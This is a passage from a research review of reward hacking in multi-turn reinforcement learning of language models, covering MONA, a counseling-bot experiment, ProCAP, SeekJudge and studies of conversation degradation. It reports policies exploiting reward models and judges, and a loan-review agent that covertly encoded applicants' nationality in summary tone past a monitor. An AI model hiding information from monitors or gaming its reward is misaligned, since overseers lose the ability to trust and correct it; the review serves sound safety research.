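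Wang and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these judges, but they used several to choose among four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark. Qwen-Plus, the most accurate judge overall at 70%, raised the score from 49.3% with random choice to 55.1%, about half the gain from perfect choices. It was useful for choosing among four attempts despite its errors, but RL optimizes much harder than that.

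A shift toward early turns during training does not prove exploitation either, because it can also help the user, as it did with Kong and colleagues' informative questions.

Deployed models sometimes behave well early in a conversation but badly later on. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards.

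Front-loading would produce this pattern, but the post does not show that a reward caused it. The post describes how a finished model behaves and does not compare the model before and after RL, or models trained with different scorers. A model that handles long inputs poorly, or that had little training on long conversations, could show the same decline.

### Setting up a later reward

An early action can also change how the scorer judges a later one. Suppose that at turn 2 the policy persuades the user to agree that each recipe request "starts fresh", which looks harmless. When the policy suggests almond cake at turn 12, a scorer that sees the whole conversation treats the agreement as permission to ignore "no nuts" and gives the suggestion a score it would not otherwise have earned.

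Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient alone. Ordinary RL encourages such strategies because it credits an action with the rewards that follow. At step $i$, in state $s_i$, it favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

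$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is now a discount on later rewards and $T$ is the final step. If the overseer will misjudge step 12, the inflated reward also reinforces whatever at step 2 made the misjudgment possible.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that sum. The action is chosen to maximize

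$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what follows. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. In the dessert example, getting the user to agree to "start fresh" would earn credit only if it seemed like a good idea to the overseer at turn 2.

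In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash reviews loan applications. It must first summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes any reference to it. The agent then accepts or rejects the application based only on this summary, and it earns a reward if its decision matches a label. The researchers constructed the labels so that the applicant's cash flow predicts them 70% of the time and nationality predicts them every time. An agent that can covertly convey nationality in its summary will therefore match the labels more often.

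The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to do this. It scored higher than would be possible without nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The signal was in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant, whose label was "accept", but warned of an "extremely low margin" for an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent received the same rewards at each step, but its summaries earned no credit for the decisions that followed. It reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

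The reward for the decision taught the agent to hide information, but the monitor probably did not teach it to keep the summary looking clean. This is therefore not a clear case of a policy learning to put good behavior where the monitor looks. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it, and still encoded it in the summary. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

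More context would not have helped the monitor much, because each summary looks reasonable on its own. Detecting the bias requires comparing summaries of applications that differ only in nationality.

MONA's success also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan experiment, the overseer had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based its approval on the result. The hidden signal returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model. Basing approval on outcomes brings back the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

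MONA does not prevent reward hacking in a single step. If the overseer is given only the last exchange, it may approve of an almond cake at turn 12 as readily under MONA as under ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since one agreeable reply can earn an undeserved reward without any preparation.

MONA may also give up strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert commentators but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have rejected it. The researchers prove that MONA loses nothing if the approval equals the true future value under an optimal policy, so how much performance it loses depends on how well the overseer can predict that value. In a conversation, an early question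 about allergies might prevent a mistake ten turns later, but under MONA it earns credit only if the overseer recognizes its value when the policy asks it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the harm those systems could do too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

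## Does exploitation stop when the reward model sees more of the conversation?

An experiment at Sword Health, a digital health company, suggests that giving a context-limited reward model the missing turns is not enough to make it safe to train against. The reward model in that experiment had the conversation from the start, and the policy still exploited it.

### A counselor that opened with "Okay"

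In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to act as a counselor. In the single-turn version, the policy received a conversation with a patient and wrote the counselor's next reply. A Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, received the same conversation and scored the reply. Training ran for 200 steps of a GRPO variant, with 16 replies to each conversation.

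The full-history evaluation was MindEval, in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a judge rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The average rating peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward model's score kept rising. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found the same decline. About half of the drop came from one criterion, whether the replies sound natural and free of templates, which fell from 3.29 to 2.52. The other four fell by less, with clinical accuracy, for example, going from 3.66 to 3.54.

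The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of 20 undesirable patterns, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. In one conversation, a patient mentions meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream with her, and the trained policy asks what she was like "on that first date". The policy could have avoided this mistake using only the latest message, without any earlier turns.

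Some of these patterns are also visible only across many conversations. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that scores conversations separately cannot detect that most replies in other conversations start the same way, even if it receives each conversation in full.

The researchers repeated the experiment with short stories, which have no earlier turns for the reward model to miss. The reward again rose while the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

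### Penalties that follow the policy

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds a changing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits among those with positive advantages. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the habit in replies to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list. If a reply shows $n$ of the habits on the current list, its reward is

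$$r - \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the size of each penalty, which the researchers set to 0.5. Suppose a reply that opens with "Okay" and asks two questions at once scores 1.3, while a plainer reply scores 0.9. If both habits are on the list, the first reply drops to 0.3 and the plainer one wins. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies triggers it any longer.

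With these penalties, MindEval peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, although the reward model's score finished lower than in the run without them. "Okay" spread at first in this run too, and became less common only after a penalty covered it. This is good evidence of exploitation, because the two runs differed only in their rewards, and penalizing the habit reversed its growth. This run also shows the method's main weakness, that a habit has to spread before the language model can find it.

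### The same divergence in multi-turn RL

In single-turn RL, the earlier counselor replies came from the dataset, so the reward model never received a history that showed the policy's own habits. Baldo and colleagues thought multi-turn RL might change this. If three earlier replies had begun with "Okay", for instance, the reward model could give a lower score to a fourth that did the same.

The policy wrote up to four replies per conversation, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and the rollout's reward was the average of those scores. MindEval scores stayed high when penalties were used, but without them the scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

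The penalty list from the multi-turn run describes what the policy was learning. It contains 13 habits, several of which match the behaviors discussed earlier:

- **Verbatim recaps.** The reply lists details the patient has already given, such as the trigger, the bodily sensation and the reaction, before it gets to its question.
- **Disconnected replies.** The reply raises a topic that does not follow from the patient's latest message.
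- **Ritual closing questions.** The reply ends with a formula such as "Anything else I can support you with?"
- **Stacked questions.** The reply asks two or more things at once, a habit that also appeared in single-turn training.

None of the 13 concerns "Okay". The reward model may have penalized that repetition once it could see it, as the researchers had hoped, but they report no count of "Okay" for this run.

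The scorer already had the early turns, so the recaps could not have supplied anything missing from its input. This rules out one explanation, drawn from the theory of overjustification, that a policy might restate early turns so that a windowed scorer can see them. The recaps must have earned their reward some other way, perhaps because psychologists tend to prefer replies that show the counselor was listening. A language model, not a clinician, decided which recaps counted as padding.

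The reward model had the history in both settings, so missing input cannot be the whole cause. The model could still be using that input poorly. A scorer that rewards replies disconnected from the patient's last message may be making little use of the conversation, which would make it context-limited in the second sense. Baldo and colleagues did not test this. Dou and colleagues' method would test it by editing the conversation so that a high-scoring reply no longer fits, then checking whether the score falls.

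The experiment also has no run in which the reward model received less history. It shows that exploitation can happen when the reward model sees the full conversation, but not whether a short window would have made the exploitation worse.

### Retraining the reward model

The researchers then tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs from replies generated during single-turn training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

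When a policy was trained against the new model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 habits found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some are new, including one-word farewells such as "Night." that ignore what the patient has shared. These farewells look like an overcorrection, since many of the rejected replies in the new pairs would have been too long. But other habits, including stacked questions, restatements before a question and lectures about clinical rationale, closely resemble those the new pairs were meant to remove. Retraining may have weakened the old preferences without eliminating them.

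The new pairs probably did little to teach the reward model to use early turns. The model can recognize most of the habits they target from the reply alone or from the reply and the patient's latest message, so minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss again requires little use of earlier turns.

One round of retraining is also a limited test. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds reduced the problem, mostly in the first three. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) added adversarial examples to the training data, which made the reward models harder to exploit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models tended to drift less from the starting model, and an LLM judge preferred their replies. A more capable scorer may also help, since Gandhi and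 colleagues' dialogue exploits worked less well on a stronger judge. These findings are compatible with the Sword Health result, since a scorer that is harder to exploit can still be exploited.

Across the three counseling runs, the language model proposed 48 penalties, none of them for breaking an early instruction or contradicting an earlier reply. This is only weak evidence that the policy did neither. The language model's instructions listed padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples, so it was more likely to flag those than a forgotten detail from turn 2. Counseling patients also give few standing instructions such as "no nuts".

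### Five turns before, five turns after

Sword Health's experiment changed what the history contained, but not how much of it the scorer received. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varied that amount. Its agents complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, where a program checks the final result. In addition to that outcome reward, a frozen LLM judge labels each turn for *compliance* with the task's requirements, *adaptation* to facts already discovered, and *progress*.

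Fixed rules turn the labels into credit. Progress earns $p = 0.5$ and a step backward $-0.6$. Good use of known facts earns $a = 0.3$ and misuse $-0.6$. The rules combine them as

$$u = \max(p,a,0) + \min(p,a,0), \qquad q = \min(u,c),$$

where $q$ is the credit before further adjustments and $c$ is a ceiling set by compliance: 1 if the turn complies, $-0.2$ for a minor deviation and $-0.9$ for a serious violation. In one example, an agent must remove a song from every playlist. It has already seen the song in two playlists, but it keeps a record of only one and deletes the song there. It made progress and misused a known fact, so its credit is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. The ceiling means that nothing good about a turn can make up for a serious violation. Applied to the dessert conversation, an excellent recipe for almond cake would still get $-0.9$, provided that the judge knew about "no nuts".

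The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B four times. In every run, the judge received up to five turns before the one it was labeling. The runs differed in whether it also received five turns after that one and whether it received the policy's written reasoning. Each scenario in the table is a set of three related tasks, all of which the agent must complete. The last row is ordinary GRPO without a judge.

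| Turns shown to the judge | Policy's reasoning shown | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 before | No | 51.3% | 33.8% |
| 5 before | Yes | 51.5% | 37.9% |
| 5 before, 5 after | No | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| 5 before, 5 after | Yes | 49.7% | 29.2% |
| No judge | – | 49.4% | 29.7% |

Showing the judge later turns helped when it did not see the policy's reasoning and hurt when it did. The judge given the most text was no more useful than no judge. Zhong and colleagues suggest that reasoning from ten surrounding turns distracted the judge from the turn it was supposed to label. That is plausible, but each row comes from one training run. The largest difference in the last column is 17 of 195 scenarios, and the smaller ones could easily be chance.

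A separate test measured how often each judge's labels matched reference labels on 400 turns. The $F_1$ column covers only the best and worst labels, which have the largest effect on credit. All the judges received the policy's reasoning.

| Turns shown to the judge | Agreement | $F_1$, best and worst labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 before | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| 4 before, 1 after | 74.3% | 71.5% |
| 10 before | 70.8% | 70.6% |
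| 9 before, 1 after | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| 5 before, 5 after | 73.7% | 70.2% |

Extending the history from five turns to ten lowered agreement with the reference labels by 3.4 points. An AI model produced those labels, so some of the disagreements may be errors in the reference. Agreement also predicted training results poorly. The judges in the first and last rows differ by only half a point in agreement, but their policies completed 37.9% and 29.2% of scenarios.

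*ProCAP* does not test a window too short to hold the early instructions, because every version of the judge always receives the full text of the task, including the equivalent of "no nuts". The window can still cut off an early discovery. If the agent finds the second playlist in turn 3 and forgets it in turn 12, a judge that sees only the five preceding turns has no record of it and is instructed not to guess at omitted history. The closest parallel in a conversation is a reply that contradicts an answer from many turns ago. Zhong and colleagues do not report whether such mistakes became more common during training.

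The judge's average credit rose from 0.266 to 0.430 during training with the default five-turn window, and the trained policy completed 51.5% of tasks, compared with 16.9% for the starting model. These results don't resemble the Sword Health divergence. But throughout training, the reward also included the program's check of the final result, which made it harder for a policy to gain reward by raising the judge's credit alone.

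### What later turns add

The later turns in *ProCAP* raise the question of when to judge a reply, since the user's next message may reveal a mistake that the reply conceals, for example by complaining about the almonds. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a judge's assessment of an action changes as it is shown what happened next. The judge was JEV, a model that returns choices and scores instead of text, and it assessed agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator.

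JEV first scored 2,849 actions from 167 attempts, about 17 per attempt, using only the events up to each action. The researchers then revealed more of each attempt and measured how far the actions moved in JEV's ranking. Adding only the immediate result of each action moved actions by an average of 1.95 places, and revealing the whole attempt moved them by 3.30. For comparison, randomly shuffling 17 actions would move each one by an average of between five and six places.

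One agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold. With only part of the attempt visible, JEV scored that placement 0.79 and the later step of opening the microwave only 0.20. With the whole attempt visible, the scores became 0.60 and 0.76. The second ranking is clearly better, but a change in ranking is not always an improvement.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with JEV's scores, which they added to the advantages from an outcome reward. They varied both what JEV saw and what they asked it. WebShop, in the last column, is a simulated online store.

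| JEV's view | Question | Success, ALFWorld | Success, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Outcome reward only | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |

When JEV saw the whole attempt, asking whether each action helped produced the best policy, but asking "Will the task succeed?" produced the worst one on ALFWorld. If JEV can see how the attempt ended, its answer to "Will the task succeed?" is nearly the same for every action. With that question, actions that achieved a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing, compared with 0.36 when the question was whether the action helped. A judge that saw all twelve turns of the dessert conversation would have the same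 problem if asked whether the user ended up satisfied, because it would give the almond cake and the baked apples equal credit.

These results fit the *ProCAP* runs better than they first appear to. JEV never received the policy's private reasoning, and later turns also helped in *ProCAP* when the judge did not receive it. But neither study withheld the beginning of the conversation. JEV always had the goal and everything that led up to the action, so its shifting rankings show the value of seeing what follows the action but don't measure the effect of missing turn 1.

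### When extra input hides the evidence

Giving a judge more input can also make it worse at using evidence it already had. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SeekJudge* with judges of computer-use agents, which work through a long series of screenshots. They selected 123 attempts in which a single screenshot was enough to determine whether the agent had succeeded. They always gave the judge, which was based on an eight-billion-parameter model, that screenshot, and then added others from the same attempt.

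The judge's $F_1$ fell from 68% to 61%. Meaningless images that took up the same amount of input caused no such drop, so length alone was not the problem. The content of the other screenshots interfered with the judge's use of the decisive one. The share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded also fell, from 56% to 45%, while the judge rejected slightly fewer of the real successes. This shift is dangerous for training because a policy can exploit a judge that accepts failures much more easily than one that rejects successes.

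SeekJudge, the researchers' alternative, first converts the attempt into a short text record with entries for every step. One component searches this record for the step that matters, and another answers a specific question about one screenshot at a time. For an attempt with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's largest single input is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge, which processes many screenshots together. The equivalent for a long conversation would be to find the user's restrictions and then check the reply against each of them.

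Wan and colleagues trained policies against both judges and a third, OS-Themis, while a separate program checked the same attempts. The table shows how many percentage points the pass rates rose over 75 training steps and how often the policies succeeded on test tasks.

| Judge used as reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the program | Difference | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
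| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |

Most of the improvement that CUAJudge reported did not appear in the program's verdicts. The program is sometimes wrong. In a separate comparison with a different judge, a person reviewed 71 disagreements between the program and that judge without knowing which verdict was which, and agreed with the judge in 48 of them. But to explain the large difference between CUAJudge and SeekJudge, such errors would have to be far more common under CUAJudge. CUAJudge's policy also did worse on the test tasks.

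The comparison does not isolate the effect of reading many screenshots at once. SeekJudge uses a model trained specifically for judging and gives a graded reward that includes credit for individual steps, whereas CUAJudge returns only pass or fail. OS-Themis also returns only pass or fail, and its input grows with the length of the attempt, yet its difference was the smallest of the three. It was strict, passing fewer attempts than the program did throughout training.

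## Could the limits of the underlying model explain the same failures?

A policy might suggest almond cake at turn 12 because language models are bad at using what a user wrote many turns earlier. In that case, the policy would ignore "no nuts" even if the reward model had read the whole conversation, so a short scoring window would not be the cause.

### The same task in pieces

The best-known evidence for this rival explanation comes from giving models the same information either in one message or over several. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions that normally fit in one message into pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds one fact per message. A model that answers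 before the user mentions melting may reply "three hours", but the right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, with another model playing the user. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

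Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, which let the researchers separate two kinds of loss. For a set of scores $S$ on one instruction, they define *aptitude* $A$ and *unreliability* $U$ as

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at ten problems. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine problems six or seven times out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

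The actual results were closer to the second case. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. But when answers are either right or wrong, a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts has the same aptitude as one that succeeds every time, so the models could still solve most of the problems sometimes, but not necessarily often.

### Answering too early

Much of the unreliability seems to come from premature answers. In the code and math tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answering early left more chances to succeed, since one correct attempt was enough, yet the scores were still lower. Harder problems may also invite earlier guesses, so the comparison doesn't prove that guessing early causes failure. But the answers also grew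 longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same tasks given in one message. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to models filling gaps with assumptions and then failing to discard them when the user supplies the facts.

In the snowball problem, the model fails to correct an early answer after learning a new fact late in the conversation. The almond cake example is different because the model learns of the "no nuts" restriction early and fails to use it in a later answer. The summarization task is a closer match to that example. The user supplied new documents in each of eight turns, and in the last summary, 20% of the citations went to documents from turn 8, compared with 8% for turn 2. Models favored the first and last turns over those in between, so they may be more likely to overlook a restriction mentioned in turn 3 than one mentioned in turn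 1.

### How newer models do

The 39% figure describes models from 2025 and earlier. Li, Li and colleagues ran the same six tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). Splitting the instruction lowered scores on a 100-point scale by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Within the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was still about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

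On some tasks, models now lose little accuracy when they receive information gradually. In Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of grade-school math problems when each was given in one message and 96% when the user revealed the details over three turns. Its accuracy fell to 80.5% when the user also revised details and switched tasks. On a search benchmark, however, revealing details gradually was enough to lower its accuracy from 65% to 46%.

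Even the best models tested have also failed many tasks on *MultiChallenge*, the multi-turn benchmark on which Mehta and Chen's model improved. The top score was 41.4% when Sirdeshmukh (2025) introduced the benchmark. In a later update by Scale Labs, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7%, but the best score for editing earlier versions of a text was only 57.5%. Scale revised the dataset and the judge between the two results, so not all of the rise reflects better models. Newer models have come out since the update.

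### Ambiguity, habit or the model's own replies

Three papers from 2026 try to explain why a model that can do a task from one message fails when the same task comes in several. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame ambiguity about what the user wants. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *FOUND IN CONVERSATION*, argue that the model has the necessary competence but behaves badly in conversations. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, trace part of the problem to the model's own earlier replies. Each proposes a remedy:

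| Paper | Model and tasks | Remedy | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | One message, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, four tasks | Rewrite the conversation as one request | 48.5% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, math | Train on the model's own one-message behavior | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, four tasks | Train with earlier replies removed from the reference | 52.8% | 66.1% | 79.3% |

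Liu and colleagues argue that the model falls back on what an average user would want because users leave things out, and that neither a larger model nor better training can supply the missing information. They propose a "mediator", a language model that reads the transcript and writes out the complete request, following rules that another model extracted from five example tasks of each type. The mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised it only to 56.5%. This is good evidence that lack of access to the facts was not the models' main problem.

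The mediator's success is weaker evidence for ambiguity. By the last turn, the user has supplied every requirement, and the mediator works from the same transcript as the assistant, so rewriting it cannot add information the user never gave. One of the mediator's learned rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's responses, so it may succeed for the reason Zheng and colleagues propose.

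Chen and colleagues show that training can close most of the gap without a stronger model to learn from. They first teach the model by imitation to wait or ask when information is missing. Then one copy of the model, the student, receives the conversation in pieces and writes its own replies, while another copy, the teacher, receives all the pieces in one message. Training moves the student's word probabilities for the final answer toward the teacher's. After training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their original one-message accuracy on math.

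One-message accuracy barely changed for the four larger models and fell from 60.2% to 52.6% for the smallest, so the training had not simply taught the models more math. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is "behavioral rather than capability-bound". Combining facts from several messages is arguably a capability in its own right, though, and the training may have created it instead of uncovering it. Even so, if a small add-on to the model's weights is enough to create the skill, lacking it was not much of a limit. The result covers small models and mostly cooperative users, and it may not extend to users who keep changing their minds.

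The most informative experiment in *MAIGO* involves no training. Zheng and colleagues took finished conversations, deleted all the model's earlier replies but kept the user's messages, and had Qwen2.5 7B answer the last message again.

| Task | Accuracy with its earlier replies | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Math | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
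| Code | 74.4% | 79.9% |

Only the model's own text had changed. Deleting it recovered roughly 60% of the gap to one-message accuracy for function calls and math, but only about a fifth for database queries. Zheng and colleagues apply the same idea in training. At each intermediate turn, their method moves the model toward the probabilities that a reference copy assigns when given only the user's messages.

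However, removing old replies does not always help. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in almost 3,000 conversations with five models, and the average score rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls but fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 14.9 points across all the tasks.

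They also took conversations where the model had failed at a task it could solve from one message, and replaced one reply at a time. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success. That figure overstates the effect of any single reply, because each conversation had about six replies to try and rerunning a conversation can change its outcome. In a control experiment with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than an ordinary rerun did.

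Together, these results favor Chen and colleagues' view that the model mostly has the competence it needs and that its own early replies are one important obstacle to using it. Real users may be ambiguous, but the users in these tests eventually state everything the model needs.

### What would count as a real limit?

A capability limit should persist across many samples. If the policy keeps a constraint with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ attempts is

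$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.4$, ten attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one compliant reply. Ten failures in a row are only modest evidence of a limit, since they are still compatible with a $p$ of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. A hundred failures in a row would lower that bound to about 3%. The large rise in unreliability suggests that most failures in Laban and Hayashi's study would not recur on every attempt.

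If the underlying model's limits cause these failures, some should also persist after the user repeats the requirements. When the user restated every requirement in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% for the original instruction. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt that the final message allowed. Tack and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.5 on database queries. When the user switched tasks, restating the current request at every turn raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved from one message. The latest message contained the requirements, so forgetting cannot explain the remaining errors, and something else in the conversation was interfering with the models' performance.

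Reminders are less useful for ruling out a limit on the reward model's context. If the policy suggests almond cake right after the user repeats "no nuts", a short reward model context is a poor explanation, because it would have included the reminder. If the policy avoids nuts after the reminder, it may have failed to use the early message, or it may have learned in training that only recent messages affect the score.

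The performance of Yang's models barely declined over long conversations once their training covered instructions from earlier turns. Training would not have overcome a fixed limit on the use of early turns so easily.

### How much this explains

A model can drop constraints even when the reward it was trained on isn't faulty. Models lose track of requirements in many settings, and neglecting the middle turns of a conversation is enough to cause occasional errors like the almond cake. The same weakness could make good behavior fade over a long conversation, as with the safeguards OpenAI described.

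This explains contradictions less well, because models in the split-instruction tests tended to keep their earlier answers. A different weakness may be responsible. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions. Models that had initially declined to choose an answer later switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rates, up to 50%. This suggests that the models responded to suggestions without properly weighing their content. That could be a limit of the model or a tendency to agree that it learned from rewards.

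The underlying model's limits explain restating and re-asking even less well. A policy that has lost track of "no nuts" might ask about it again, but Laban and Hayashi's models more often erred by answering when they should have asked. Baldo and colleagues' counselor repeated patients' details accurately enough for an evaluator to call the recaps verbatim, so it had not lost track of them. A general weakness with long conversations also doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues' software agents repeated commands far more after training, or why a penalty almost eliminated the repetition.

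The studies also tested chat models that had already been trained to be helpful, so none of these results cleanly measures the *underlying* model. Liu and colleagues describe early guessing as a rational response to that training, and Chen and colleagues write that rewards for the immediate next turn reinforce early guessing. Neither paper tests the claim by comparing a model before and after such training.

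RL can make a failure more common even if the failure existed before training. Suppose a weakness with early turns makes the policy suggest nuts in 20% of its replies to users who have ruled them out. In a group of eight sampled replies, there is an 83% chance that at least one contains nuts. If the starting rate were 0.1%, the chance would be under 1%. At the 20% rate, a reward model whose context no longer includes the restriction, and which scores nut recipes slightly higher, would reinforce violations from the first training step.

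If the model could never keep the constraint, RL would have less room to amplify the failure. All eight replies would contain nuts, and their scores would only determine which nut recipes became more common. RL can more easily change the inconsistent failures that Laban and Hayashi found, making them rarer if the scorer uses turn 1 and more common if it doesn't.

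## Could training on single turns explain the same failures?

Single-turn RL never trains a policy to continue a conversation containing its own earlier replies, but in use, each reply becomes part of the input for the next. On this explanation, the policy fails because it was not trained to do this, and it would fail even if the reward model had used each full conversation history and scored every reply correctly.

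Suppose that the training histories never contain a nut recipe after the user has written "no nuts", and that the policy breaks the restriction in 2% of its replies to them. Suppose also that the policy tends to copy its earlier replies, so once a nut recipe is in the history, it suggests another 40% of the time. Training would never reveal the 40%. In a real conversation, the chance of at least one slip in the first eleven replies is about 20%, so the violation rate at turn 12 is

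$$0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.20 \times 0.40 \approx 9.6\%,$$

almost five times the rate in training. This mismatch between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it meets in use is called *covariate shift*. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, because correct scores for one set of histories carry little information about another.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes some math conversations in which a detail the model invented in one turn persisted through several later turns and led to a wrong final answer.

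### Whose history?

The most useful test comes from Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, who introduced a multi-turn method called REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two alternative replies, $y$ and $y'$, and plays both conversations out to the end. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, $s$ and $s'$, and training fits the new policy $\pi$ to

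$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}\right) \approx r(s) - r(s').$$

The left side measures how far the update has shifted the policy toward $y$ and away from $y'$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. Both conversations are identical up to the two replies, so the difference in their final scores estimates how much better one reply was than the other.

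Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with versions that used conversation histories from a dataset or trained only the last reply. All of them started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and a larger Llama simulated the user in conversations of up to five turns. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy to the starting model.

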